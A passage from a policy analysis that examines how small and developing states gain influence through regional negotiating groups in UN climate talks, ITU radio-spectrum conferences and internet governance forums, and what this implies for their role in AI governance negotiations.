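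The Global Fund could provide a much better test if it ever opens. It would help some countries before others, so researchers could compare the first group with similar countries still waiting. They could count, before and after the money arrives, the specific changes each country proposes to UN texts on AI and how many appear in the final version. If the funded countries began to get more changes adopted, that would support building capacity first. To test the opposite view, researchers could check whether countries that gained a seat in a body such as the institutes' network later attracted more funding and testers than similar countries that did not.

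Donors could easily ruin the first comparison by choosing countries that were already active in negotiations, so they would have to choose by lottery or by a fixed rule such as income per person. Until somebody runs such a comparison, a government that can afford only one thing should probably hire three or four testers, who could check the models its ministries buy and read a draft standard before the next meeting.

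## Do states win more by negotiating as a region? The climate record

Three or four testers could read a draft standard for their government, but they could hardly follow a dozen negotiations at once or persuade a large power to change its position. Poor states have had this problem in the UN climate talks for more than thirty years. Many have dealt with it by joining negotiating groups, whose members agree on a position and let one representative speak for all. AI diplomacy is too new to show whether this works, but the climate record is long enough to be a fair test.

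### Consensus and overlapping groups

The states that joined the UN's 1992 climate convention meet every year at a conference known as a COP. Governments failed to agree on a voting rule at the first COP in 1995 and still have none (EconoTimes, *Al Gore Seeks a New Voting Threshold for COP31 Climate Decisions*, 2026). They therefore decide by consensus, which means a text passes if nobody formally objects.

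Because UN climate conferences decide by consensus, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, formally has the same power to stop a text as the United States. But the official who chairs the conference decides whether an objection counts. In Copenhagen in 2009, about half a dozen governments, including Tuvalu's and Sudan's, stopped the conference from adopting the Copenhagen Accord. In Cancún a year later, Mexico's foreign minister, who chaired the conference, declared the main agreements adopted while Bolivia was still objecting. A small state that objects alone may be overruled, so it needs allies even when it has a veto.

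Most states have several sets of allies. *Who Speaks for Africa at COP?* (Markiewicz, Gandah and Micinski, 2024) counts at least fourteen negotiating groups and finds that every African country belongs to three or more. Comoros and Mali belong to seven each. *Fragmentation in the climate change negotiations* (Klöck et al., 2020) sorts the groups into regional ones, global ones formed around climate, and global ones that deal with many subjects.

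Membership in several groups can put a country on both sides of an argument. Comoros belongs to the Arab Group, which includes large oil exporters, and to the group of small island states, which want the world to stop burning oil. This may be useful if Comoros can explain each group's position to the other, but its diplomats can't support both positions in the same negotiation.

### How African states form a position

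The African Group of Negotiators has existed since 1995 and includes all 54 African members of the UN. Its chair changes every two years and rotates among the continent's five regions. A lead coordinator handles each subject on the agenda, such as adaptation to the effects of climate change. There is no fixed procedure for choosing coordinators. They usually volunteer, or the chair asks for nominations, according to *Understanding the African Group of Negotiators in the multilateral negotiations* (2024).

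A common position starts with national officials and experts, who report what their governments want. The coordinators turn these views into a draft, with help from a team of African specialists and from the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The group then discusses the draft in a plenary. The African Ministerial Conference on the Environment (AMCEN) gives political guidance, and a committee of heads of state, CAHOSCC, approves the common position.

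| Body | Who takes part | How often it meets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Group of Negotiators | Officials and experts from 54 states | Three plenaries a year, plus UN sessions | The AU, the African Development Bank, two UN agencies, Germany's environment ministry and two other organisations |
| AMCEN | Environment ministers | Every two years, with special sessions in between | A trust fund run by the UN Environment Programme |
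| CAHOSCC | Heads of state | At least once a year, beside the AU summit | Not public |

The African chair next takes the position to the Group of 77 and China, where African countries make up about 40 percent of the members. The group also includes Saudi Arabia, India and most small island states, so the African text may change again before any rich country sees it. Markiewicz and colleagues note that the three African tiers let the continent take a common position on some subjects but make it slower to react.

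The African Group's preparations take up much of the year. Oppong-Ansah's *AGN meets in Accra to shape Africa’s agenda for COP31, COP32* (2026) reports that the group held a three-day strategy meeting in Accra from 30 March 2026. In June it met for two days in Bonn before the UN's mid-year session, according to GNA's *AGN seeks united African position as Bonn climate talks begin* (2026). In 2025 it also met for two days in Belém, Brazil, just before COP30. Governments may still make their own submissions, which the group's chair described to Dialogue Earth as support for the common one, with room for national circumstances.

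The African Group had negotiated for fourteen years before the AU set up CAHOSCC in 2009, and for eighteen before an AU summit defined how the three bodies relate. *Understanding the African Group of Negotiators* argues that African negotiators no longer have a "hollow mandate", as scholars used to say of negotiators from developing countries because they arrived without political instructions. *African Enfranchisement in Global Climate Change Negotiations* links the group's improvement to money, better information and clearer mandates from African leaders.

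However, much of the money comes from outside. Markiewicz and colleagues warn that foreign funders could influence the group's priorities, and some negotiators have criticised the content of training that American and European donors pay for. Without those donors, the group would have to find the money elsewhere or meet less often.

### The island alliance

The most celebrated group of weak states in the climate talks, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), is cross-regional. Twenty-four island states from every UN region formed it in 1990, led by the Maldives, Vanuatu, and Trinidad and Tobago. It now has 39 members in the Caribbean, the Pacific, Africa and Asia. Together, they have less than 1 percent of the world's population, land, economic output and greenhouse gas emissions, according to *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012).

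AOSIS has a simpler structure than the African system. It has no charter, regular budget or permanent secretariat, so the UN mission of whichever member holds the chair does most of the work. Diplomats consult in New York during the year and meet throughout each COP. Donors and sympathetic organisations help pay for advisers and training. Some members also hire experts from abroad. Tuvalu's activity owed a lot to its chief negotiator, Ian Fry, an Australian-born former Greenpeace activist.

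One of the alliance's first successes was a seat on the Bureau, the small committee that helps run the climate conferences. Until then, only the five UN regional groups had seats. The islands later won places on the boards of several climate funds. They evidently did not think the African, Asian and Latin American groups could represent them well enough.

Betzold and colleagues review several explanations for the alliance's influence: a strong moral case, good scientific evidence, skilled leadership and a shared threat. The island states also prepared early and proposed texts before other groups had settled their views. In 1994 they submitted a draft treaty that would have required rich countries to cut their emissions by 20 percent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had much weaker targets, but it was the first climate treaty to set binding cuts for rich countries.

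### Two island demands that succeeded

AOSIS started asking governments to keep global warming below 1.5°C in 2008, when most rich countries were discussing a limit of 2°C. The least developed countries soon joined it, and by the end of 2009 about a hundred states supported the 1.5°C limit. The Copenhagen Accord kept the 2°C limit but provided for a later review that would consider 1.5°C. The Cancún conference confirmed the review, which ran from 2013 to 2015. Its experts concluded that 2°C of warming would not be safe.

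At the Paris conference in 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a coalition of rich and poor countries that eventually included the European Union and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits governments to holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The island states deserve much of the credit for the 1.5°C goal, since they were the first to ask for it and kept asking for seven years. But they also needed the expert review and the support of large powers. The agreement also let each country choose its own emissions target, which probably made the goal easier for large emitters to accept.

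Negotiating as a region has had less effect on the temperature. 2024 was the first full calendar year above 1.5°C of warming, and existing policies could lead to 2.8°C this century, according to Inter Press Service's *Africa Makes Some Gains but Faces Major Setbacks At COP31* (2026). The islands changed the negotiated text and the standard by which people judge governments, but they could not make other countries close their coal plants.

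Their other large demand took much longer. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of AOSIS, proposed an insurance pool in which industrialised countries would pay for losses from rising seas. Governments left it out of the 1992 convention. They first wrote "loss and damage" into a COP decision in 2007 and created a body to study it in 2013, shortly after a typhoon killed thousands of people in the Philippines. In Paris they gave the subject its own article, but the accompanying decision ruled out liability or compensation. In Glasgow in 2021 the Group of 77 asked for a funding facility, but governments agreed only to hold a series of discussions.

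A year later, at COP27 in Egypt, governments agreed to create the fund. Pakistan, which had just suffered catastrophic floods, chaired the Group of 77, and an African country was the host. The European Union dropped its opposition in the last days, leaving the United States almost alone, and the United States then gave way. Markiewicz and colleagues cite the fund as a success of the Group of 77 but also credit African environmental groups with promoting the issue. It is hard to say how much each of these factors contributed. AOSIS had tried for 31 years to get a fund and failed on its own, though without AOSIS there might have been no demand for the others to support.

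Contributions had reached about $700 million by mid-2024, which is tiny compared with the damage. An analysis cited by Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) found that Nepal's $20 million claim for loss and damage covers 0.7 percent of the cost of its floods.

### What the studies can measure

These histories show what groups asked for and what they eventually got, but not what would have happened if each state had negotiated alone. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, comes closest to testing this statistically. Between September 2009 and August 2010, Weiler's research team asked delegates from 58 countries for their positions on eight subjects, including emission cuts and money for adaptation. Weiler then compared the answers with the Cancún Agreements of December 2010. Some delegates skipped questions, so the comparison produced 382 scores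 instead of 464.

Each score measures how close the outcome was to what the country wanted:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from the outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

On adaptation finance, for instance, 0 meant voluntary private money and 100 meant that industrialised countries must pay about $100 billion a year. If the outcome were 70, the largest possible miss would be 70 points, so a country that wanted 90 would miss by 20 and score 71. A country that wanted 70 would score 100, even if its delegate had never spoken.

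Weiler found that the largest economies scored more than 30 points higher than the smallest, other things being equal. The countries most vulnerable to climate change scored about 16 points higher than the least vulnerable. Countries with extreme positions lost between 0.58 and 1 point of success for each point of distance from the average position. The United States had one of the lowest overall scores, partly because its positions were far from everyone else's. Delegation size made no clear difference once Weiler took wealth into account.

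The result on vulnerability fits the idea that small islands have moral influence. The result on extreme positions might also mean that groups help their members, because those with unusual demands have to moderate them before the group speaks. But it may partly reflect how consensus works. A compromise usually ends up near the middle, so countries that start there score well whether or not they persuaded anyone. Weiler did not test whether belonging to a group raised a country's score. The study used group membership to adjust its margins of error, since members of a group tend to behave alike, and estimated how much each subject mattered to a country partly from groups' statements.

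Betzold and colleagues studied whether AOSIS stayed united by counting how often certain words appeared in each of 176 written submissions by the alliance or its members. The share of references that came from AOSIS as a group fell sharply, especially on mitigation (cutting emissions).

| Period | References to mitigation made by the group | References to adaptation made by the group |
|---|---|---|
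| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

Betzold and colleagues found that most individual submissions on these two subjects repeated the group's position or added detail, so the apparent collapse was probably not a real one. For example, AOSIS wanted rich countries to cut emissions by at least 40 percent by 2020, and the Maldives asked for 45 percent. Tuvalu alone accounted for 21 percent of the references to mitigation in the last period. Public documents can't show the arguments inside a group, so the islands may have been less united than they looked.

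AOSIS members disagreed about forests. Papua New Guinea has a lot of forest and wanted to sell carbon credits for protecting it, while Tuvalu opposed bringing these credits into the carbon market. AOSIS never made a joint submission on the subject. A shared threat kept the islands united on emission targets, but not on a rule that could earn one member money and that another considered harmful.

Research on the African Group relies more on case studies. *Africa in the global climate change negotiations* (Roger and Belliethathan, 2016) concludes that the group became much more active and had a greater effect on the results, notably at Nairobi in 2006, Copenhagen in 2009 and Durban in 2011. *Understanding the African Group of Negotiators* reviews earlier work, in which some scholars call Africa a "muted voice" and others describe a strong and united one since Copenhagen. It gives the group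 considerable credit for making adaptation more prominent, but describes the evidence on how overlapping memberships affect its unity as still anecdotal.

The African Group got an adaptation goal into the Paris Agreement, but not the kind it wanted. In 2013 it became the first to spell out what such a goal should contain, and it asked for a number linked to the cost of adapting. Mexico and a group of Latin American countries preferred an aspirational goal. Governments finally adopted a qualitative goal that the European Union and another group had proposed.

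### Where the African position failed

Roger and Belliethathan list Copenhagen as a place where Africa had influence, but it is also where African unity broke down most publicly. A month earlier, at talks in Barcelona, African negotiators had refused to continue until rich countries spent more time discussing their own emission cuts, and the other governments agreed. But midway through the Copenhagen conference, Ethiopian prime minister Meles Zenawi, who led the African heads of state committee, announced a new offer on finance after talks with the French president.

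Meles asked for $10 billion a year at first, rising to $100 billion by 2020, and acknowledged that this scaled back Africa's expectations. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the Group of 77, attacked the offer, and African campaigners accused Meles of undermining the continent's own negotiators. South Africa then worked out the final Accord with the United States, China, India and Brazil in a meeting where most African countries had no seat, and Sudan denounced the result.

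The Accord promised almost exactly the sums that Meles had named, which may be why some scholars see African influence where others see a split. However, Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, had suggested the figure of $100 billion that June, so Meles may have moved Africa towards the rich countries' offer rather than moving them towards Africa's position. The three-tier system did not prevent this change because it came from the top tier. Nelson (2016), in *Africa’s Regional Powers and Climate Change Negotiations*, points out that Africa's largest states also have their own interests. Nigeria sells oil, and South Africa uses a great deal of energy.

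The demand that the convention recognise Africa's "special needs and special circumstances" failed for a different reason. African governments mostly agreed on it, but other developing countries did not. The climate convention already gives special status to the least developed countries and small islands, which together make up about two-thirds of the African Group. Recognising the whole continent would therefore have mattered most to countries outside those groups, such as Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

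A position that unites a region can still split the larger coalition the region needs. Asian and Latin American governments asked why Africa should come first, because vulnerability influences who gets money. The convention has no agreed way to measure vulnerability, so evidence could not settle the question. The Paris Agreement did not mention Africa's special status. African heads of state renewed their demand for that status in February 2023, according to MyJoyOnline (2023), again without success.

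The finance promised in Copenhagen also arrived late. By the OECD's count, rich countries provided and mobilised about $83 billion in 2020 and first passed $100 billion in 2022, much of it in loans. In 2016, African ministers had complained that even the full amount was well below what was needed, according to SARDC's *Climate change negotiations*. Africa receives about 3 percent of the world's climate finance. In 2024, the African Group asked for $1.3 trillion a year for developing countries. The Baku conference set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 and mentioned $1.3 trillion only as a broader aim that includes private money.

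In Antalya, the African Group and its allies won a formal place on the agenda for a climate finance programme, despite resistance from wealthy countries. They did not get a separate agenda item on the promise, made a year earlier, to triple adaptation finance by 2035. That promise did not specify the figure to be tripled. Tripling from $40 billion would mean $120 billion a year, but governments left Antalya without deciding on that number.

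### The Africa Climate Summits

Since 2023, African leaders have also held their own climate summits shortly before the COP. These are the closest climate equivalent to a regional AI forum, because governments use them to agree on a text that they then take to a global meeting.

Kenya and the African Union hosted the first Africa Climate Summit in Nairobi in September 2023. The resulting Nairobi Declaration was meant to be a basis for Africa's common position at COP28, which started less than three months later. In it, leaders called for a global carbon tax, including charges on fossil fuel trade, shipping and aviation. They also asked for debt relief and enough investment to raise Africa's renewable energy capacity from 56 gigawatts to at least 300 by 2030.

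COP28 did not adopt a carbon tax. Governments did agree to work towards tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, but the host of COP28 and the European Union were already promoting that goal, and the G20 supported it a few days after the Nairobi summit. The agreement therefore should not be credited to Nairobi. The tax proposal made more progress outside the COP decisions, where Kenya, France and Barbados set up a task force on international levies.

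The second summit took place in Addis Ababa in September 2025. Its declaration put more emphasis on adaptation and grant finance, and leaders announced a plan to raise $50 billion a year for African climate projects. Two months later, COP30 called for tripling adaptation finance. The least developed countries had campaigned hard for that, so the summit was at most one influence among several. Leaders in Addis Ababa also supported Ethiopia's bid to host COP32, and Ethiopia won. This was a real gain because a host can influence the agenda, but it was Africa's turn to host and the choice was largely up to African governments.

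Neither summit produced a distinctive demand that clearly reached a final COP decision. The timing made this harder. In July 2025, two months before the second summit, the African Group's chair was already working to align the group's position with guidance from the environment ministers, according to Power Shift Africa's *AGN Aligns with AMCEN to Shape Africa’s Unified Climate Strategy*. A September summit can raise money and attract attention, but it comes late for changing a negotiating text. It also gives African leaders another place to announce something their negotiators have not agreed on. The African Group might get more from a summit in March.

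### What the power to block is worth

The Antalya climate summit showed that small states can help block an agreement more easily than they can win the terms they want. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall agreement, the Antalya pact, with no clear reference to reducing fossil fuels. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) describes how the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama refused it, along with the European Union, Britain and Norway. The pact failed, but the islands did not get the language they wanted on fossil fuels.

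Developing countries were split over whether to include a plan to move away from fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the African Group, the Arab Group and some small islands and least developed countries opposed including it. The article relies on unnamed sources and comes from Third World Network, an advocacy group that blames the European Union for the pact's collapse. But the split is plausible, since several African governments want to sell more oil and gas.

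Some of the states that consensus is supposed to protect want to change it. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed amending the convention to allow votes when consensus fails, and Tuvalu wants governments to examine voting options. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that governments in Antalya again put the Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposal on hold. Consensus gives both the island states and Saudi Arabia a veto, but a veto is more useful to a country that prefers no agreement. The island states need other countries to act, so a blocked text is usually a defeat for them or, at best, a way to avoid a worse defeat.

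### What carries over to AI

AI has no comparable negotiation yet. The governments that meet in New York in May 2027 will discuss common understandings, not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly can pass its own AI resolutions by majority vote. If the New York text requires consensus, a group of African or Caribbean states could hold it up, but that threat would give them leverage only over governments that want the text. The United States has already opposed one UN resolution on AI and might be happy to see another text fail.

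The islands' moral argument would also be harder to make about AI. Scientists could show that rising seas threaten Tuvalu before Germany, but they can't yet say which countries an advanced AI system would harm first. Evidence that a model is less safe in Kiswahili or Jamaican Patois is probably the nearest equivalent. The UN's scientific panel could help by confirming such findings, as the expert review did for the 1.5°C goal.

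African governments planning an AI forum could copy the climate group's working methods without waiting for a treaty. A yearly forum would need coordinators for subjects such as model testing and incident reporting, who would have to meet several times between forums. It would also need a rule, which Africa badly lacked in Copenhagen, about who may change the common position during a negotiation.

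The island alliance suggests that states should choose partners by shared problems as well as by continent. Barbados, Malawi and Samoa all buy AI from foreign companies that have little commercial reason to test it in local languages. These three countries might agree to demand this testing more easily than Kenya and Nigeria would agree on whether to slow down frontier AI. An African forum could still prepare Africa's part of the demand, as long as its members don't ask for something that only Africa would receive.

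## Do regional groups give small states weight in telecommunications and internet bodies?

African governments already prepare jointly for negotiations on radio frequencies, using the kind of system an AI forum would need. Every few years they take joint proposals to a conference that revises a binding treaty. Many of the same countries also send people to yearly internet forums, which are open to anyone and have no power to make decisions. Comparing the two is useful because the countries are equally short of money and staff in both.

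### How governments divide the radio spectrum

Radio signals cross borders, so a transmitter in one country can interfere with telephones in the next. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) tries to prevent this through a treaty, the Radio Regulations, which divides the spectrum into bands and allocates each to one or more uses, such as mobile phones, satellites or aviation. Each government then decides who may use each band within its borders. Governments revise the treaty at a World Radiocommunication Conference, usually every four years. The last one, in Dubai in late 2023, approved 43 new resolutions, and 151 states signed the results, according to ITU.

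The conference lasts about four weeks, but most of the work happens earlier. Koh (2026), who led the US delegation in 2019, described the cycle to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*. Each conference sets the agenda for the next. Experts from governments and companies then spend years studying each item. A few months before the next conference, a preparatory meeting compiles the options into a report, which largely sets the limits of the negotiation. Delegates who first read the agenda just before the conference have therefore missed most of the chances to influence the outcome.

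Six regional organisations prepare common proposals during those years. They cover Africa, the Arab states, the Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Americas, and Russia and its neighbours. Koh says much of the real diplomacy at a conference takes place through these groups, whose leaders typically serve as vice-chairs of the conference.

Some regional groups include powerful states alongside small ones. The group for the Americas includes the United States as well as the Caribbean islands, and China and Japan prepare alongside Pacific island states. Koh points out that the Americas group's planning meetings can determine whether US proposals reach the conference with regional backing. Barbados can therefore offer support that the United States wants, but it can't draft a position without the United States taking part. African states can draft positions among themselves because their group has no member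 of comparable power.

### From a national committee to an African proposal

The African Telecommunications Union has 52 member states and a headquarters in Nairobi. Its preparations for the next conference, in Shanghai in late 2027, have five steps:

1. Each government works out its own views. Uganda's regulator scheduled a two-day meeting of its national committee for June 2026, according to UCC's *Third National Preparatory Committee Meeting (NPC 27-3)* (2026).
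2. Neighbours compare their views. West African experts met in Abuja that same week to draft positions for the African Telecommunications Union, according to ECOWAS (2026), their regional bloc. Southern African states met in Luanda in August, as allAfrica's *Position coordonnée de la SADC à la Conférence mondiale des radiocommunications* (2026) reports.
3. Continental working groups, with coordinators for individual agenda items, turn these views into recommendations.
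4. Members discuss the recommendations at four preparatory meetings. They held the first two in Maseru in 2024 and Nairobi in 2025, and planned the third for Tunisia in 2026. The fourth, in August or September 2027, will adopt the final proposals once members have seen ITU's report on the options.
5. During the conference, African delegations meet as needed to check how their proposals are doing and revise them.

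The fifth step gives the group a set procedure for changing its position under pressure, so it doesn't have to rely on whichever leader speaks first. The whole system is fairly lean. ITU's *Regional preparation for WRC-27* lists eight meetings scheduled by the Americas group for the same conference. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *The 3rd Meeting of the APT Conference Preparatory Group for WRC-27 (APG27-3)* (2026) records 856 delegates, including those online, at the third Asia-Pacific meeting alone.

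### How many supporters make a proposal "common"

According to the African Telecommunications Union's *Inter-regional Information Session (IRIS) on WRC-27* (2025), a proposal can become an African Common Proposal if at least 15 members support it and fewer than eight object, or if fewer than 15 support it and none object.

Suppose 15 members want to open a band to satellites, seven want to keep it for mobile phones, and the other 30 have no view. The proposal to open the band passes, but an eighth objection would defeat it. If it had only 14 supporters, a single objection would be enough to defeat it.

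Some of these proposals are therefore common only in a loose sense, but the rule suits a region where many governments have no opinion on many of the items. The Asia-Pacific group had a similar rule in 2019, when ten of its 38 members could carry a proposal if no more than five opposed it, according to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *APT views and Preliminary Common Proposals* (2019). Even so, African states don't agree on everything. Before the 2015 conference, they had common positions on 64 of 82 issues, which the African Telecommunications Union (2015) considered a significant achievement.

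An AI forum could use the same rule. It could then adopt a demand for mandatory testing supported by Kenya, South Africa and thirteen other countries, even if Nigeria and six others objected. Fifteen supporters is far fewer than the two-thirds majority the AU's Executive Council needs when consensus fails, so specific demands would be easier to adopt. But a company facing one would soon ask how many governments really supported it.

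### Africa's 54 votes

Every ITU member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays towards the budget, as National Law Review's *WRC-19 and process international spectrum decisions* explains. Africa has 54 of the 194 members:

54 ÷ 194 ≈ 0.28, or about 28 percent

If every ITU member voted yes or no, a proposal would need 98 votes. A united Africa would have more than half of those and need 44 from elsewhere. In practice the threshold is lower, because abstentions don't count and members behind on their dues can't vote. At one point in 2012, 17 of the then 193 members had lost their vote, according to ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts?*. But some of the states in arrears may well be African, which would also shrink the bloc.

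Governments almost never vote at radio conferences. They decide by consensus, as in the climate talks, and Koh says they usually treat a vote as a sign that diplomacy has failed. PolicyTracker's *WRC-19* explains that they rely on consensus because ITU does not police the Radio Regulations. Governments obey the regulations because they have agreed to them. If African states and their allies outvoted the United States on satellites, they would still need American satellite operators to follow the rule.

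The number of African members still matters, because nobody can plausibly announce a consensus when more than a quarter of the members object. As long as African delegations stay together, a government that needs a frequency band for its own industry has good reason to find out what they want in return.

Members do vote in elections for ITU's governing Council. In November 2026, 19 African states were competing for the continent's 13 reserved seats (Ndong, 2026, *Télécoms : l'Afrique veut peser sur les orientations mondiales de l'UIT*). African governments had held four meetings to prepare for the Doha conference that would elect the Council, the last in Abidjan in September (allAfrica, 2026, *Gouvernance des télécommunications*). With six more candidates than seats, they had apparently found it harder to agree on who should run than on telecommunications policy.

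### What happened to one African proposal

In October 2023, African states submitted a proposal on the frequency bands between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz, which satellite operators want for fast internet connections. Few of these states could afford to launch the satellites concerned. Governments claim frequencies and orbital positions by filing plans with the ITU, and later applicants have to work around earlier ones. Governments normally have seven years to bring a satellite into use, so a country that can't pay for one until 2045 may find the useful positions taken.

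In its *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2023), the African Telecommunications Union asked ITU to study fairer access to these bands and asked the 2027 conference to decide on it. The Union did not ask for a reserved position for every country, as exists in some lower bands, because such plans tie everyone to the technology in use when they are drawn up.

The conference accepted the subject but changed the wording. The African draft called for the 2027 conference to "decide on the spectrum usage" of the bands, while the working group's version, reproduced in ITU's *Agenda Item 10*, called for it to "consider technical and regulatory measures". The final text is ITU's *Resolution 131 (WRC-23)* (2023).

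| Subject | African proposal | Resolution 131 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Can "restrict and sometimes prevent" access | Can cause difficulties for later applicants |
| States that filed early | "Need to take all practical measures" to help newcomers | "Can take practical measures" |
| Rules for fair access | None exist yet in these bands | More are needed |
| Existing satellite systems | No explicit protection | Studies must avoid adverse effects on them |
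| Task for the 2027 conference | Decide how to use the bands fairly | Take "appropriate action" |

African states lost some sharp wording and had to accept protection for systems already in place. But they got every government at the conference to agree that fair access requires additional rules, which goes further than their own draft. They set the agenda but haven't yet changed the outcome, because Resolution 131 provides only for a study and a discussion.

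According to ECOWAS, John Omo, the secretary-general of the African Telecommunications Union, said that all six of the union's proposals for the 2027 agenda succeeded. The ITU counts 19 specific items on the agenda, so six would be almost a third. Omo's figure may slightly overstate Africa's influence, since other regions can propose the same subjects. Still, the agenda also includes a second item from the same African document, on protecting radio telescopes in remote "quiet zones" from satellite constellations.

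### Preparing for Shanghai

A South African official, Mandla Mchunu, chairs the group studying access to the satellite bands. Mchunu's *WRC-27 agenda item 1.6* (2025) lists the options and their supporters. The United States wants no change. China and, to some extent, the European group would give preference to countries with few or no satellites registered in these bands. African countries have their own plan, and four Balkan states have suggested a variation. By June 2026 there were four formal options, according to UCC's *Brief of AI 1.6* (2026), where "AI" means "agenda item".

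African states also want to remove the seven-year deadline, which is hard to meet for a government that has to borrow the money for a satellite. Without the deadline, however, governments could claim positions they never intend to use, and poorer latecomers would again find them occupied. Opponents also argue that first come, first served has made efficient use of the orbit, and that nobody has offered a workable replacement.

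Because the conference works by consensus, a compromise close to the Chinese and European option seems more likely than the full African plan. That compromise would still benefit countries without satellites, and it might not be under discussion if African countries had not raised the subject in 2023.

The preparations also show how little capacity the African group has. In 2025 it sent four papers on satellite procedures to one of ITU's working parties, then provisionally withdrew two because the working party had too much to do. By comparison, Koh notes that the United States had 167 delegates at the 2019 conference and China had 183. With a common proposal, each African government doesn't have to prepare all 19 items alone, but someone still has to follow each item for four years.

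### The internet forums

Governments agreed to create the Internet Governance Forum at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, where some developing countries wanted more public control over the internet and the United States resisted. Both sides could accept a yearly discussion. Since the first meeting, in Athens in 2006, the forum has been open to officials, companies, campaigners, engineers and anyone else interested. It has no treaty to revise and can't make binding decisions, but its organisers publish "messages" that summarise the discussions.

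The regional versions work much the same way. The Caribbean's began in 2005, a year before the global forum first met. A forum for Latin America and the Caribbean followed in 2008, and the African forum first met in 2012. They publish their own messages, and their organisers hold sessions at the global forum.

The global meeting attracts thousands of people, and civil society groups often outnumber governments. Location strongly affects who attends. When Nairobi hosted the forum in 2011, roughly half of the participants were African. This gives Africans a greater presence, but no African delegation comes with instructions to secure particular wording in a text.

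Funding is mostly voluntary. Governments, companies and internet organisations contribute to a UN trust fund, and the host country pays for much of the yearly meeting. The African forum relies on the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the AU Commission and its hosts. In Latin America, the organisation that distributes the region's internet addresses has provided much of the support. These arrangements have kept the forums going for years, although sponsors can withdraw at any time.

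There is little evidence that regional messages change the global forum. Nobody seems to have traced them systematically, and success would be hard to define because the global forum's own messages don't commit anyone to anything. Participants value the meetings. At a workshop described in United Nations University's *Learning from the Global Majority*, Julián Casasbuenas of the Colombian group Colnodo stressed the role of the Latin American and Caribbean forum in shaping digital policy. Other participants thought AI governance should copy the internet's open approach. The Caribbean forum also helped produce a policy framework for its own region. Such results can be worthwhile, but they do not give small states more weight elsewhere.

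In December 2025, the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. It had previously renewed the forum for five years and then for ten. The review also called for more stable funding but did not give the forum power to make decisions. Talk Africa's *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* quotes Dr. Seck of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, who promised to turn the review into "concrete actions".

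ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, falls between a forum and a rule-maker. Governments advise it through a Governmental Advisory Committee, and its board needs a 60 percent vote to reject advice on which they all agree. ICANN pays for some delegates from poorer countries to attend and offers fellowships to newcomers, which helps people who could not otherwise afford the trip. It is less clear whether they speak once they are there. Transcripts of the committee's meetings are public, so a researcher could count how often funded delegates speak, but no such count is well known.

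The dispute over the domain ".amazon" is better evidence about influence. In April 2013, Latin American and Caribbean ministers rejected the online retailer's application for the name, which they associated with the river and its forest. Brazil and Peru took the objection to the committee, where governments agreed that July to advise against the application. ICANN's board rejected it in 2014. The region had influence for several years because it had a specific demand and a decision to contest, but Amazon challenged the rejection, won before an independent panel in 2017, and eventually got its domain.

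### A deadline is not enough

The contrast between radio and the internet forums suggests that regional preparation is useful when it leads up to a decision with a fixed date. Governments then have to choose a specific demand and settle their differences before that date, and afterwards they can see whether the demand succeeded. An African forum on internet policy can postpone a disagreement until the next year, but engineers with a proposal for the radio conference in Shanghai have to resolve theirs before it meets.

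Another ITU conference in Dubai, where governments met in December 2012 to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications, is a serious counterexample. Governments knew the date, and the African Telecommunication Union's *African Common Proposals* (2012) shows that African states had prepared. According to LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012), Egypt had more or less coordinated the African and Arab states' proposals.

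Developing countries also had enough votes to win. After more than a week of stalemate, Iran called a vote on whether the preamble should include states' right of access to international telecommunications. The addition passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions, according to EDRi's *WCIT*. Because abstentions don't count, 56 votes would have been enough, two more than the number of African members today.

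The victory helped wreck the agreement, which only 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed. IP-Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012) reports that the non-signatories, including the United States, the European Union's members and Japan, could keep to the old treaty. Kenya also refused to sign, which broke African unity. LIRNEasia thought Kenya had too much to lose if the internet became less seamless.

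ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said the 89 signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without internet access, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International*. But the signatories could not bind the countries where many of the largest internet companies were based. They got a few things they wanted, though, such as a resolution on connecting landlocked countries and small islands.

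So a fixed date for agreement helps only if the powerful states need an agreement, as they usually do at radio conferences. An American satellite company, for example, wants to operate over Africa without interference, and Koh argues that failure to agree would harm many parties in unpredictable ways. In 2012, however, the United States didn't need a new treaty because it preferred the old one and could keep it.

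Telecommunications regulators also often collect licence fees and can pay for their own engineers to travel, whereas an AI safety office has no such income. The African radio group's success may therefore be due as much to money and long experience as to the calendar.

AI governance currently looks more like the 2012 conference. The UN's AI dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027 to agree on a text, so African states have a reason to hold a preparatory meeting or two before then. But an American company can release a model without following that text, and the US government has little need for an agreement.

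African states also cannot simply move AI safety into ITU. At the agency's 2024 standards assembly, governments adopted a resolution on AI in telecommunications, but negotiators held off attempts to have ITU's standards arm work on AI safety, according to DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the Internet*.

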